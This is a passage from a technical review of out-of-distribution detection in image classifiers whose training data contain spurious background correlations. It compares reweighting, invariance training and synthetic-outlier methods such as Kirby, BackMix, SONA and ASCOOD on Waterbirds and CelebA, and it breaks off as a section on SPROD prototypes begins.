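Log-likelihood is a stricter measure than accuracy because it also rewards confidence in the correct answer. This classifier does worst on a test set made up almost entirely of minority birds, where its average loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.47. Guessing from equal class frequencies gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The classifier therefore predicts at least as well as the class frequencies under any pairing of class and nuisance, which is the basic guarantee of nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), but it still fails at detection.

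With a fixed at 2, the worst-case loss is smallest at b = 0, where it is 0.13. Perfect reweighting would produce this classifier, which completely ignores the background behind birds. The benefit for detection therefore depends on how close training gets to b = 0, and beating the class frequencies is weak evidence that it got close.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Even the ideal classifier has no guaranteed behavior on photographs of boats, which belong to none of the training classes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* measures performance on one test distribution at a time, and its guarantee holds for each member of a family of distributions in which the label is always one of the training classes. A photograph of a boat has probability zero under all of these distributions, so a classifier could give boats any output without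 changing its measured performance.

A small change to the toy classifier makes this concrete:

ℓ = a·s + b·z·(1 − s²)

Every bird has an object cue s of +1 or −1, so the background term vanishes and the bird scores 2.00, as it does with the ideal classifier. A boat has s = 0 and scores b. If b is 2.20, every boat scores higher than every bird and the AUROC is 0%, even though the classifier is fully robust to the background on birds.

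A real network is unlikely to learn exactly this function. The same layers process birds and boats, so a network that has learned to ignore the water behind a duck may well ignore it behind a boat too. But that is an assumption about how networks generalise, and it needs experimental support.

The guarantee does help with the scores of ID inputs. A robust classifier should be confident about minority birds as well as majority birds, which lets the detector use a higher threshold. Zhang and Ranganath likewise say that detection relies on strong classification across all ID inputs.

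A guarantee that also covered outliers would need assumptions about them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn to detect outliers for all distributions, however much in-distribution training data it has.

### Object features that overlook new classes

Even if the background has no influence on the output, including for outliers, an outlier can still get a confident output because of its object. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* contains an example that shows why, although it is meant to illustrate optimal classification. The task is to tell cows from penguins. Possible representations include the whole animal, cut out from its background, and the number of legs.

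The leg count and the whole animal both determine the label, and neither depends on whether the animal stands on grass or snow. By the paper's Theorem 1, both representations achieve the best possible performance under every relationship between animal and background. But they differ greatly in how useful they are for detecting outliers. A horse has four legs, so a classifier that counts legs will classify it as a cow with full confidence, and no detector given only the leg count could flag it. A detector given the whole animal would have many other features to tell a horse from a cow.

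Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, turn this kind of example into a general objection. A classifier trained only on known classes learns what separates those classes from each other, but training does not require it to learn what separates them from anything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as outliers. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. This failure does not require a spurious correlation, so removing one would probably not fix it.

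Li and colleagues tested whether the features of larger networks contain enough information to distinguish ID inputs from outliers by training a linear classifier on the features of both. This classifier is an "oracle", since a real detector has no outliers to train on. Even so, with four networks trained on ImageNet, it could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder outlier sets. Its performance improved only slowly with network size. With a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100% on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes.

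They call this shortfall irreducible, but a linear test can't establish that. If the two ID classes have feature values −1 and +1 and the outliers have 0, a linear classifier gets an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates the outliers from the ID data perfectly. The bald men in Ming and colleagues' plot similarly lie between the two hair-colour clusters. The shortfall is better treated as an estimate of how much information is missing.

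According to Li and colleagues, confidence scores have a further problem because they measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, whereas OOD detection depends on whether it belongs to any of them. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should give them low confidence scores even though they are ID. In their tests, the AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Photographs of striped textures, which are OOD, received such high confidence scores that detection was close to chance.

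The objection is more serious for a third species of gull than for the boat on the lake. A boat looks much less like a duck than a dog looks like a cat, so much cruder features would be enough to detect it as an outlier. The networks in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments also started from pretrained weights, and probably had such features before they were trained on the two ID classes. Li and colleagues do not vary the correlation between nuisance and label in any of their experiments, so their results put an upper limit on what robustness could achieve but do not measure what it does achieve.

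### Five methods for invariance

Ming and colleagues had already tested whether training methods designed for robustness would help. These methods divide the training data into *environments*, such as photographs with water and photographs with land, and discourage the network from learning patterns that hold in only some of them.

**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** looks for a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version that Ming and colleagues used minimises

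Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w multiplies all the logits f. The derivative is zero if making the outputs slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment.

**Risk extrapolation (REx)** penalises the variance of Rₑ across environments, so that the classifier does about equally well in each.

**Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO)**, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group by repeatedly raising the weight of groups with a high loss during training.

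**Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN)** are trained against a second network that predicts the environment from the representation. The conditional version, **CDANN**, is designed to hide the environment within each class.

The table gives results for shared-nuisance outliers using the energy score, as means ± standard deviations over four runs.

| Training | FPR95, Waterbirds (ρ = 0.7) | AUROC, Waterbirds (ρ = 0.7) | FPR95, CelebA (ρ ≈ 0.8) | AUROC, CelebA (ρ ≈ 0.8) |
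|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 80.98 ± 4.45 | 71.28 ± 4.12 | 82.04 ± 2.64 |
| IRM | 72.41 ± 13.27 | 81.29 ± 5.24 | 70.09 ± 3.67 | 82.66 ± 3.28 |
| GDRO | 70.79 ± 11.51 | 82.94 ± 4.59 | 68.77 ± 4.56 | 83.39 ± 3.12 |
| REx | 73.83 ± 15.26 | 81.25 ± 4.99 | 72.43 ± 3.21 | 81.88 ± 3.19 |
| DANN | 72.81 ± 13.47 | 81.11 ± 6.21 | 70.01 ± 7.47 | 82.30 ± 9.89 |
| CDANN | 72.37 ± 14.20 | 82.13 ± 3.53 | 69.87 ± 4.19 | 82.93 ± 4.55 |

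GDRO has the best mean on both datasets, but its AUROC is only about 0.6 standard errors above ERM's on each. The invariance methods have higher AUROC than ERM in nine of ten comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five methods share one ERM baseline per dataset, and an unluckily low baseline would make them all look better.

The experiment could also have missed a useful improvement of a few points. On Waterbirds, the difference between GDRO and ERM needed to be about 6.4 points to reach two standard errors, so the results rule out only a large gain.

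Ming and colleagues say the results agree with their theorem that a classifier can satisfy an invariance requirement and still use the nuisance. They can't show more than that, because their only classification results for these networks are average accuracies. On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, ERM reached 96.64% and the other methods between 96.08% and 96.67%. Without accuracy on the minority groups, we cannot tell whether any of the methods made the classifier more robust. If none did, the experiment gives little evidence about whether robustness helps detection.

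### Why these methods may not have produced robustness

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the five methods failed to improve detection because using them in this way does not necessarily make a classifier robust.

IRM and REx have difficulty here because each environment has only one background. Every photograph in one environment shows water and every photograph in the other shows land, so what the classifier learns about one background does not constrain what it learns about the other. A classifier that uses the background fully can satisfy both methods. The image reveals its environment, so the probabilities that are correct for the training data as a whole are also correct within each environment, and IRM's derivative is zero. If the two backgrounds are equally common and equally informative, the average loss is also the same in both environments, so REx's penalty is zero too.

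The methods need environments that differ in the link between nuisance and label. Suppose one collection of bird photographs has ρ = 0.9 and another has ρ = 0.7. The best background weight is 2.20 in the first collection and 0.85 in the second. No single weight is best for both, so IRM favors removing the background. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge that IRM can still fail if the environments are too few or too similar.

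DANN can remove information about the bird as well as the background, because hiding the background from the second network amounts to requiring independence on the original data instead of the reweighted data.

CDANN avoids this by comparing backgrounds only within a class, but its requirement can still be too strict. For example, a duck's webbed feet may be visible when it stands on land and hidden when it swims. A feature that responds to webbed feet then varies with the background within the waterbird class, so CDANN discourages it, even though it is excellent evidence of a duck on land. Zhang and Ranganath show that, for some families of distributions, a classifier under this constraint never does better than their reweighted classifier and sometimes does worse.

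In that proof, CDANN's constraint is equivalent to joint independence on the reweighted data, which Zhang and Ranganath also impose for feature-based detection. This is consistent, since they recommend reweighting alone for output-based scores. But Ming and colleagues evaluated CDANN only with the energy score, which is output-based. By Zhang and Ranganath's reasoning, the feature-based Mahalanobis score would have been a fairer test.

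### Two accounts of GDRO's groups

The two papers differ on how GDRO was set up. Ming and colleagues define a group as a combination of class and environment, such as waterbirds on land. Zhang and Ranganath say the groups were backgrounds only, because the software library, DomainBed, requires every class to appear in each environment. Ming and colleagues say they used DomainBed for "most" of their training objectives, so it is unclear whether GDRO was one of them.

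The table gives the worst-group loss in the toy model at ρ = 0.9, when the classes are equally common and so are the backgrounds.

| Definition of groups | Worst-group loss, background ignored (b = 0) | Worst-group loss, background used (b = 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Class and background | 0.13 | 0.80 |

If the groups are defined by background, nine-tenths of each group are majority birds, so using the background lowers the worst-group loss. GDRO would then encourage the reliance on background that it is supposed to prevent. If each combination of class and background is its own group, the loss on minority birds is no longer averaged with the loss on majority birds, and GDRO strongly favours ignoring the background.

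Zhang and Ranganath also object that, even with the correct groups, GDRO considers only the worst group's loss. Suppose landbirds on water are so hard to recognise that their loss cannot fall below 0.4. GDRO then rates equally a classifier that is 99% confident in the correct class for all other birds and one that is only 67% confident, since 67% confidence also gives a loss of 0.4. An output-based detector would work much better with the first classifier.

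These explanations are plausible, but Zhang and Ranganath did not test them by retraining the methods with different environments or groups. This would have been fairly simple for GDRO.

### How far reweighting outperforms them

Zhang and Ranganath compared reweighting with the five methods on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, again with the energy score and four runs. They trained a new ERM baseline and a reweighted network, and took the results for the other methods from Ming and colleagues. The table below shows all the uncertainties converted to standard errors.

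| Training | AUROC | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.98 ± 2.22 | Ming and colleagues |
| GDRO | 82.94 ± 2.29 | Ming and colleagues |
| ERM | 82.14 ± 1.55 | Zhang and Ranganath |
| Reweighting | 86.86 ± 1.59 | Zhang and Ranganath |

Reweighting gains 4.7 points over the ERM baseline from the same paper. If the runs are independent, this is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference. Zhang and Ranganath call the improvement statistically significant, but with four runs per method, a standard t-test at the usual 5% level would require about 2.4 standard errors. A test that paired runs with the same seed might be more sensitive.

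The evidence that reweighting is better than GDRO is weaker still. Its lead of 3.9 points is about 1.4 standard errors. The two networks also come from different papers with different baselines. GDRO gained 2.0 points over its baseline, and the difference between the two gains is about 0.7 standard errors. Reweighting probably helps on this task, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that GDRO helps less.

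Outside this table, reweighting also improved detection with maximum softmax probability (MSP) on other datasets and on three further versions of Waterbirds, which makes a real benefit more likely. Those experiments did not compare reweighting with the invariance methods.

### Accuracy and detection do not always move together

To show that the benefit comes from robustness, Zhang and Ranganath measured classification accuracy on test sets where nuisance and label are unrelated. The table gives accuracy in per cent, ± two standard errors.

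| Dataset | ρ | ERM | Reweighting | Reweighting + joint independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.7 | 69.66 ± 2.13 | 73.93 ± 0.05 | 73.60 ± 0.47 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 48.89 ± 0.00 | 75.91 ± 0.35 | 76.12 ± 0.10 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 93.12 ± 0.45 | 92.94 ± 0.40 | 88.82 ± 0.79 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 89.36 ± 0.84 | 90.92 ± 0.85 | 89.97 ± 1.47 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 89.14 ± 0.63 | 90.16 ± 0.48 | 90.12 ± 0.64 |
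| CelebA | 0.9 | 84.65 ± 0.71 | 88.95 ± 0.74 | 88.59 ± 0.61 |

At ρ = 0.9, reweighting raises accuracy on all three datasets. On the coloured digits, accuracy rises by 27 points, to close to the 75% that the digit alone allows. Output-based detection also improves, which Zhang and Ranganath take as evidence that it is correlated with accuracy.

Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7 does not fit this pattern. The energy score's AUROC rose by 4.7 points there, although accuracy was nearly the same with reweighting (92.94%) as with ERM (93.12%). On the coloured digits, reweighting greatly improved accuracy but did not improve the energy score. Accuracy and feature-based detection can even move in opposite directions. On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, adding joint independence lowered accuracy by more than 4 points compared with ERM but significantly improved the Mahalanobis score.

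The Waterbirds result is not necessarily evidence against the theory. In the toy model, reducing the background weight from 0.85 to 0 changes no bird's predicted class, but it lowers the boat's score and raises minority birds' scores. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input falls on, so it can stay the same when the scores improve in this way. Average log-likelihood or each group's scores would be a better check.

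Experiments on a wider range of training methods also suggest that classification results are a poor proxy for detection performance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluates 21 detectors and finds almost no rank correlation (0.04) between ID accuracy and detection performance. The correlation with calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy, is slightly stronger at −0.17. Both measures use ordinary ID data rather than data in which the link between nuisance and label has changed, so these findings do not directly test Zhang and Ranganath's claim.

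Improving detection can also reduce robustness. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a set of extra images. The second network detected most kinds of new class better, but its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift was more than 10% lower. Covariate shift in their study means changes in how the images look, not new pairings of nuisance and label.

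### Robust classifiers with unchanged features

Last-layer retraining is the clearest example of robustness that cannot help a feature-based detector, because it leaves the features unchanged. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) observes that ERM networks learn features of both the object and the background. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a smaller dataset with groups of equal size.

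Retraining the last layer with deep feature reweighting (DFR) can make a large difference to classification. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), DFR raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55%. On a skin-lesion dataset where the nuisance was a patch in the image, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell considerably. The paper questions whether retraining the last layer removes every unwanted feature from the classifier's predictions.

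A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score from the penultimate layer depends only on the features, which DFR leaves unchanged, so every input keeps the same score after retraining. A classifier's worst-group accuracy can therefore rise by 20 points without any change in feature-based detection.

Output-based scores could improve under DFR, since the new last layer may give the background less weight. But that layer could also give more weight to object features that respond to parts of an empty scene, so the net effect is hard to predict. Researchers do not appear to have tested DFR on outliers that share nuisance attributes with the training data.

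The same seems to be true of *Just Train Twice* (2021), which improves accuracy on minority groups without knowing each training image's group. It trains a classifier, gives more weight to the images that classifier gets wrong, and trains again. A classifier that relies on the background should make most of its mistakes on minority birds. Zohrabi and colleagues also use misclassified images to find hidden groups, but their experiments compare detectors on existing networks and do not include classifiers trained for robustness.

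Detection may fail before the classifier starts making mistakes. Between ρ = 0.73 and ρ = 0.88, the toy classifier makes no mistakes on minority birds, although boats already score higher than they do. A second round of training would then have nothing to correct. Real classifiers do make some mistakes in this range, especially early in training, so the method might still find enough minority birds to be useful.

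## Training on synthetic outliers that keep the background

Reweighting and the invariance methods train a network only on known classes, so their training loss doesn't cover outliers such as a photograph of a boat. *Outlier exposure* adds outliers to the training data and penalises the classifier for being confident about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and report that it significantly improved detection on images and text, including for kinds of outlier absent from training.

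### The outlier exposure loss

With K classes, let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

(average of −ln p_y(x) over ID inputs) + λ · (average of KL(u ‖ p(x′)) over outliers)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, where p_y(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output for an outlier x′. The divergence is zero when the output is uniform and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes, it is 0.51 at 90% confidence and 1.61 at 99%. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

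*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that someone has to scrape, curate or download the outliers. The usual choice is a large collection of unrelated images, but these rarely have the same backgrounds as the training data.

In the toy classifier ℓ = a·s + b·z, a car in a showroom has s = 0 and z = 0, so its output is already uniform and its penalty is zero for any background weight b. A boat on water has ℓ = b, so its penalty is 0.51 at b = 2.20 and disappears only at b = 0. Of these two outliers, only the boat therefore pushes the background weight down during training.

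A real network may well be confident about the car at first, but it can learn to be uncertain whenever the background is a showroom, because showrooms never appear behind the training birds. That rule does not help it recognize a boat on a lake as an outlier, since lakes do appear behind the training birds.

In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of training outliers matters on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. Without outlier exposure, the AUROC was 87.9%. It rose to 92.6% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection, but fell to 77.3–77.6% with textures, scenes or flowers. Classification accuracy also fell with those three sets, from 95.8% to 76.1–81.1%. Losses this large suggest that narrow outlier sets did more damage than unfamiliar backgrounds alone would explain.

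### Kirby: erase the object and fill the hole

Another way to get outliers is to destroy the object in each training image and keep the background. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023) call their version Kirby in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their motivation was a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled pictures of the sea as ships with an average confidence of about 60%.

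Kirby works as follows:

1. Compute a *class activation map*, which scores each region of the image by how much it supports the class.
2. Erase every region that scores at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Fill the hole with nearby pixel values, working inwards from its edge.
4. In half of the cases, use a patch far from the hole instead of the whole filled image.
5. Train a small *rejection network* on the classifier's features to separate the original images from the new outliers.

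The filling may leave traces where the object used to be, and Step 4 compensates for these because a network could otherwise learn to detect them. Unlike outlier exposure, Step 5 leaves the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same.

The table gives averages over six outlier sets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. The Kirby results are for a rejection network with two outputs, ID and outlier.

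| Training data | Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 48.9 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 8.3 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kirby | 9.4 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 58.7 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Kirby | 26.7 | 93.1 |

Kirby nearly matches outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and clearly beats it on CIFAR-100, without using any external images. On CIFAR-100, it does worst on scenes from Places, with an FPR95 of 72.7%, compared with at most 32.4% on the other five sets. The Places figure is hard to interpret because some of the scenes may show CIFAR-100 classes, such as sea or mountain.

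Locating the object precisely made little difference. With a version of Kirby that has a separate output for each known class, erasing a random 25–50% of the image gave an AUROC of 88.1% on CIFAR-100, and erasing the region identified by the activation map gave 88.8%. Filling the hole raised the second figure to 90.1%, and adding the patches raised it to 92.3%. A random mask of that size often covers part of the object anyway. These test outliers also come from other datasets, so the comparison does not show how important precise erasure is for outliers that share a background with the training data, such as a boat on a familiar lake.

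### BackMix: change the background and keep the label

BackMix instead uses the same kind of activation map to put known objects on new backgrounds, and trains the classifier to still predict the original label. Its training loss includes no outliers, so BackMix is a form of data augmentation.

For each training image, BackMix picks a second image at random and masks the 25% of pixels that most strongly support the second image's class. It then cuts a square covering a quarter of the masked image and pastes it onto the first. A photo of a duck on a lake might get a patch of bamboo forest but would still be labeled "waterbird".

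Wang and colleagues argue that the pasted background does the work of an auxiliary outlier. Many networks average their features over all positions in the image before classifying it. The average can be written as

r = q·r_object + (1 − q)·r_background

where q is the share of the image that the object occupies. If the background is unrelated to the label, its features only add noise to the average. Training can reduce the noise by bringing the background features close to zero, or by encoding them in separate directions from the object features. An image that contains only background would then provide little support for any class.

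An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this argument. Wang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to each training image and trained on the usual label, with no penalty for confidence. The AUROC against scenes from LSUN was 98.7%, compared with 98.4% for outlier exposure using the same unrelated images and 89.5% for ordinary training.

The argument assumes that background and label are independent. In BackMix, this holds at most for the pasted square, because the rest of the first image keeps its own background. BackMix therefore weakens the link between background and label but does not remove it, which may explain the modest results on Waterbirds. The table shows results for MSP with and without BackMix, using land and water scenes as shared-nuisance outliers.

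| ρ | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, BackMix | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, BackMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.7 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| 0.9 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 80.3 |

The gains grow with the correlation, as expected if BackMix works by weakening that correlation. At ρ = 0.9, BackMix recovers 37% of the AUROC that ordinary training loses when ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but it reverses only 15% of the increase in FPR95. The gains at ρ = 0.9 are similar with the Mahalanobis score, where FPR95 falls from 79.5% to 76.2% and AUROC rises from 76.3% to 80.5%. Wang and colleagues give no standard deviations for these results. In Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, FPR95 varied by about 13 points between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

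### SONA: put a new object in the old scene

Removing the object leaves an empty scene, so it doesn't produce outliers like a boat on a lake, which contain an object. SONA, the method in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to producing such outliers. It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

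SONA starts from a training image and adds a random amount of noise. As the model removes the noise again, SONA guides it in three ways:

- In the regions most closely tied to the original class, it pushes the image away from that class.
- In the regions least tied to the original class, it preserves the original content.
- In the regions most closely tied to a new class, it adds that class, except where this would overwrite the preserved background.

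In one example, SONA turns a barn into an airliner in much the same surroundings. It locates the regions that depict the class by comparing the diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the class name in the prompt. The classifier then trains on these images with outlier exposure, plus a penalty on the mutual information between each outlier's features and those of its source image.

Yoon and colleagues tested SONA on 200 ImageNet classes and took the names of new objects from the other 800. In the table, "near" outliers resemble ImageNet classes, and "far" outliers include textures and wildlife photographs. The values are AUROC in per cent.

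| Training | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Outlier exposure with real photographs of the other 800 classes | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| SONA without the mutual information penalty | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| SONA without the guidance that preserves the background | 84.6 | 94.2 |
| Full SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison between real and generated outliers because both use outlier exposure and the same 800 classes. SONA's outliers keep more of the training backgrounds and give better results. The last two rows isolate the effect of preserving the background, which adds 3.8 points for near outliers and 1.7 for far ones. These differences are unlikely to be noise, since the full method's standard deviation is about 0.2 points.

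SONA depends on a diffusion model trained on a huge external collection of images, so it is hard to say how well SONA would work for objects poorly represented in those images. The choice of prompts matters less. When Yoon and colleagues took the prompts from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, the AUROC for near outliers fell by only about one point.

### ASCOOD: perturb the pixels that support the class

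Regmi's method, ASCOOD, needs neither external images nor a generative model. It makes each outlier from a training image and the classifier's own gradient:

1. Compute G, the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the pixels. It shows how each pixel would have to change to raise that logit.
2. Keep the entries of G with the largest magnitude and set the others to zero.
3. Add a multiple of the result to the image, x′ = x + αG, with α large enough to destroy the object's appearance.
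4. Train the classifier on the original images with their labels and on the new images with the uniform target.

In step 4, ASCOOD standardises the features before the last layer. It subtracts the mean of an input's feature vector h from each entry and divides by the standard deviation of the entries:

h̃ = σ · (h − mean(h)) / sd(h)

The length of h̃ is then σ√(m − 1) for every input, where m is the number of features, so the network can no longer become more confident by producing longer feature vectors.

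Regmi limits confidence to keep the two loss terms in balance. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For the penalty on outliers, Regmi gives p_k − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If a two-class network is 95% confident about both a bird and an outlier, these gradients have magnitudes of 0.05 and 0.45, so the outlier's is nine times larger. At 70% confidence they are 0.30 and 0.20. Regmi writes the penalty as KL(p ‖ u), where u is the uniform distribution, but the stated gradient belongs to KL(u ‖ p). With KL(p ‖ u), the outlier's gradient at 95% confidence would be 0.14, which is still larger than the bird's.

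Adding and subtracting the gradient both damage the object if α is large, but they have opposite effects on the true-class logit. For a small α, adding raises the logit by about α‖G‖², and subtracting lowers it by about the same amount. According to Regmi, subtraction produces outliers about which the classifier is already fairly uncertain, so penalizing confidence on them has little effect on training. Addition produces images that lack a proper object but still receive a confident output, which is the error that training should correct.

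Regmi compared the two on photographs of aircraft and cars, with some models held out as outliers. The third method in the table shuffles the selected pixels.

| Outliers made by | FPR95, cars | AUROC, cars | FPR95, aircraft | AUROC, aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling pixels | 63.8 ± 3.2 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 48.0 ± 2.0 | 83.9 ± 0.4 |
| Subtracting the gradient | 60.2 ± 1.9 | 86.3 ± 0.3 | 50.2 ± 4.8 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
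| Adding the gradient | 40.8 ± 1.1 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 47.9 ± 5.4 | 89.8 ± 1.0 |

Addition is clearly better on cars. On aircraft, it improves the AUROC by 6 points but hardly changes FPR95. The explanation also fits these tasks, with 150 and 90 known classes, better than it fits Waterbirds. With only two classes, subtraction can also produce confident outliers. For example, if a bird has a waterbird logit of 3 and a landbird logit of 1, lowering the waterbird logit to −1 makes the classifier 88% confident in "landbird".

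The gradient highlights the features the classifier uses, which may not belong to the object. In the toy classifier at ρ = 0.9, the background weight of 2.20 is larger than the object weight of 2, so the largest gradient is in the background. ASCOOD could then destroy the lake, keep the duck and train the classifier to be uncertain about ducks. Regmi acknowledges that the synthesis may fail early in training, before the classifier has learned the classes. Starting from a pretrained network probably helps, and in the paper's examples from late in training, the birds are visibly altered. Kirby and BackMix have a similar risk because they use activation maps, which also depend on what the classifier has learned.

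### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives Regmi's results for shared-nuisance outliers. MixOE is a variant of outlier exposure that blends external images with training images, and CIDER trains the features with a contrastive loss.

| Method | FPR95, Waterbirds | AUROC, Waterbirds | FPR95, CelebA | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.41 | 77.18 | 56.00 | 82.53 |
| CIDER | 49.34 | 84.61 | 50.38 | 85.35 |
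| Outlier exposure | 33.26 | 92.63 | 100.00 | 70.24 |
| MixOE | 42.13 | 88.09 | 77.52 | 74.31 |
| ASCOOD | 11.37 | 97.48 | 42.62 | 86.50 |

ASCOOD has the lowest FPR95 and the highest AUROC on both datasets among the more than 30 methods Regmi compared. The improvement is very large on Waterbirds but much smaller on CelebA, where ASCOOD's AUROC is about one point above CIDER's. Both of those AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Classification accuracy is almost the same as with ordinary training (93.59% against 93.72% on Waterbirds).

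Outlier exposure did surprisingly well on Waterbirds, although its outliers were photographs of cars. These may have resembled the training backgrounds more than expected, since many car photographs include trees or grass. On CelebA, it did much worse than MSP. An FPR95 of exactly 100% alongside an AUROC of 70% could arise if more than 5% of the ID portraits received the lowest possible score. The threshold would then have to be at that minimum, and every outlier would be accepted as ID.

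ASCOOD's lead over outlier exposure comes from both its outliers and its standardised features. On cars, FPR95 was 60.30% for outlier exposure, 54.89% for ASCOOD with unstandardised features and 40.76% for ASCOOD with standardised ones, so most of the improvement came from standardisation. AUROC was 85.60%, 90.21% and 91.86% respectively, so most of that gain was present before standardisation.

### Do the training outliers resemble the test too closely?

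For Waterbirds, ASCOOD makes synthetic outliers by destroying the bird in training photographs. The results look much like the empty scenes used as outliers in the test. A classifier could therefore do well on the test by learning to be uncertain whenever no object stands out from the background, but it might still label a boat "waterbird" with high confidence.

CelebA may have the same problem. If the outliers are bald men, as in earlier papers, a portrait whose hair the gradient has destroyed could resemble them. But the gain on CelebA is small, so such a resemblance does not guarantee good detection.

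Two results suggest that the match does not fully explain the improvement on Waterbirds. Outlier exposure with cars lowered FPR95 from 60.41% to 33.26%, more than half of ASCOOD's improvement, without emptied bird photographs. Regmi's 2024 preprint reports that ASCOOD also had the lowest FPR95 on conventional outliers for Waterbirds. These include photographs of objects, but nobody chose them to share the birds' backgrounds.

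Tests with held-out classes from the same image collection more closely resemble the case of a new object in a familiar setting. The table lists AUROC in per cent for each method and for MSP after ordinary training. The COCO row uses a forerunner of BackMix, in which Wang and colleagues cut out each object along its exact outline and placed it on a random background from another image.

| Known classes | Outliers | Method | MSP | With the method |
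|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 COCO classes | 6 other COCO classes | Background replacement | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| North American birds, three splits | Other bird species | SONA | 74.6, 75.2, 76.7 | 77.5, 78.9, 79.3 |
| 90 types of aircraft | 10 other types | ASCOOD | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| 150 types of car | 46 other types | ASCOOD | 87.1 | 91.9 |

All three methods still help, but each gains far less than ASCOOD's 20 points on Waterbirds. This is partly because the held-out objects resemble the known ones, which makes them hard to detect against any background. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the Waterbirds gain comes from the training outliers resembling the test outliers.

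In the COCO experiment, background replacement gained 2.3 points on the held-out COCO classes and 10.7 points on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, from 74.9% to 85.6%. The held-out classes included cows and sheep, which often stand in the same fields as the horses in the training set. The benefit was smaller where familiar backgrounds were more likely, but cows also look more like horses than most wildlife does, which may also explain the difference.

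Wang and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 59.0% to 83.6%, when the ID test images also had their backgrounds replaced. But every ID image in that test was a composite and every outlier was an ordinary photograph, so a network trained on composites could have used the cut edges to tell them apart.

A more direct test would be to paste boats, cars and dogs onto the Waterbirds backgrounds in place of the birds. ID images and outliers would then share the same scenes and the same kind of cut edges, and differ only in the object. If ASCOOD had mainly learned to recognise scenes without an object, its FPR95 would be far higher on these images than its 11.37% on empty scenes.

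## Detection with frozen features, prototypes and background subtraction

Reweighting and outlier synthesis both require training a network for each new task, and reweighting also needs nuisance labels or a stand-in such as the image border. Another option avoids this training by leaving a pretrained network's weights unchanged ("frozen") and dealing with the background when computing the score.

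### SPROD: several prototypes per class

The method that Zohrabi and colleagues propose, SPROD, represents each class by one or more *prototypes*, which are averages of training representations. It uses class labels but no nuisance labels, and it has no settings to tune. It builds the prototypes in three stages:

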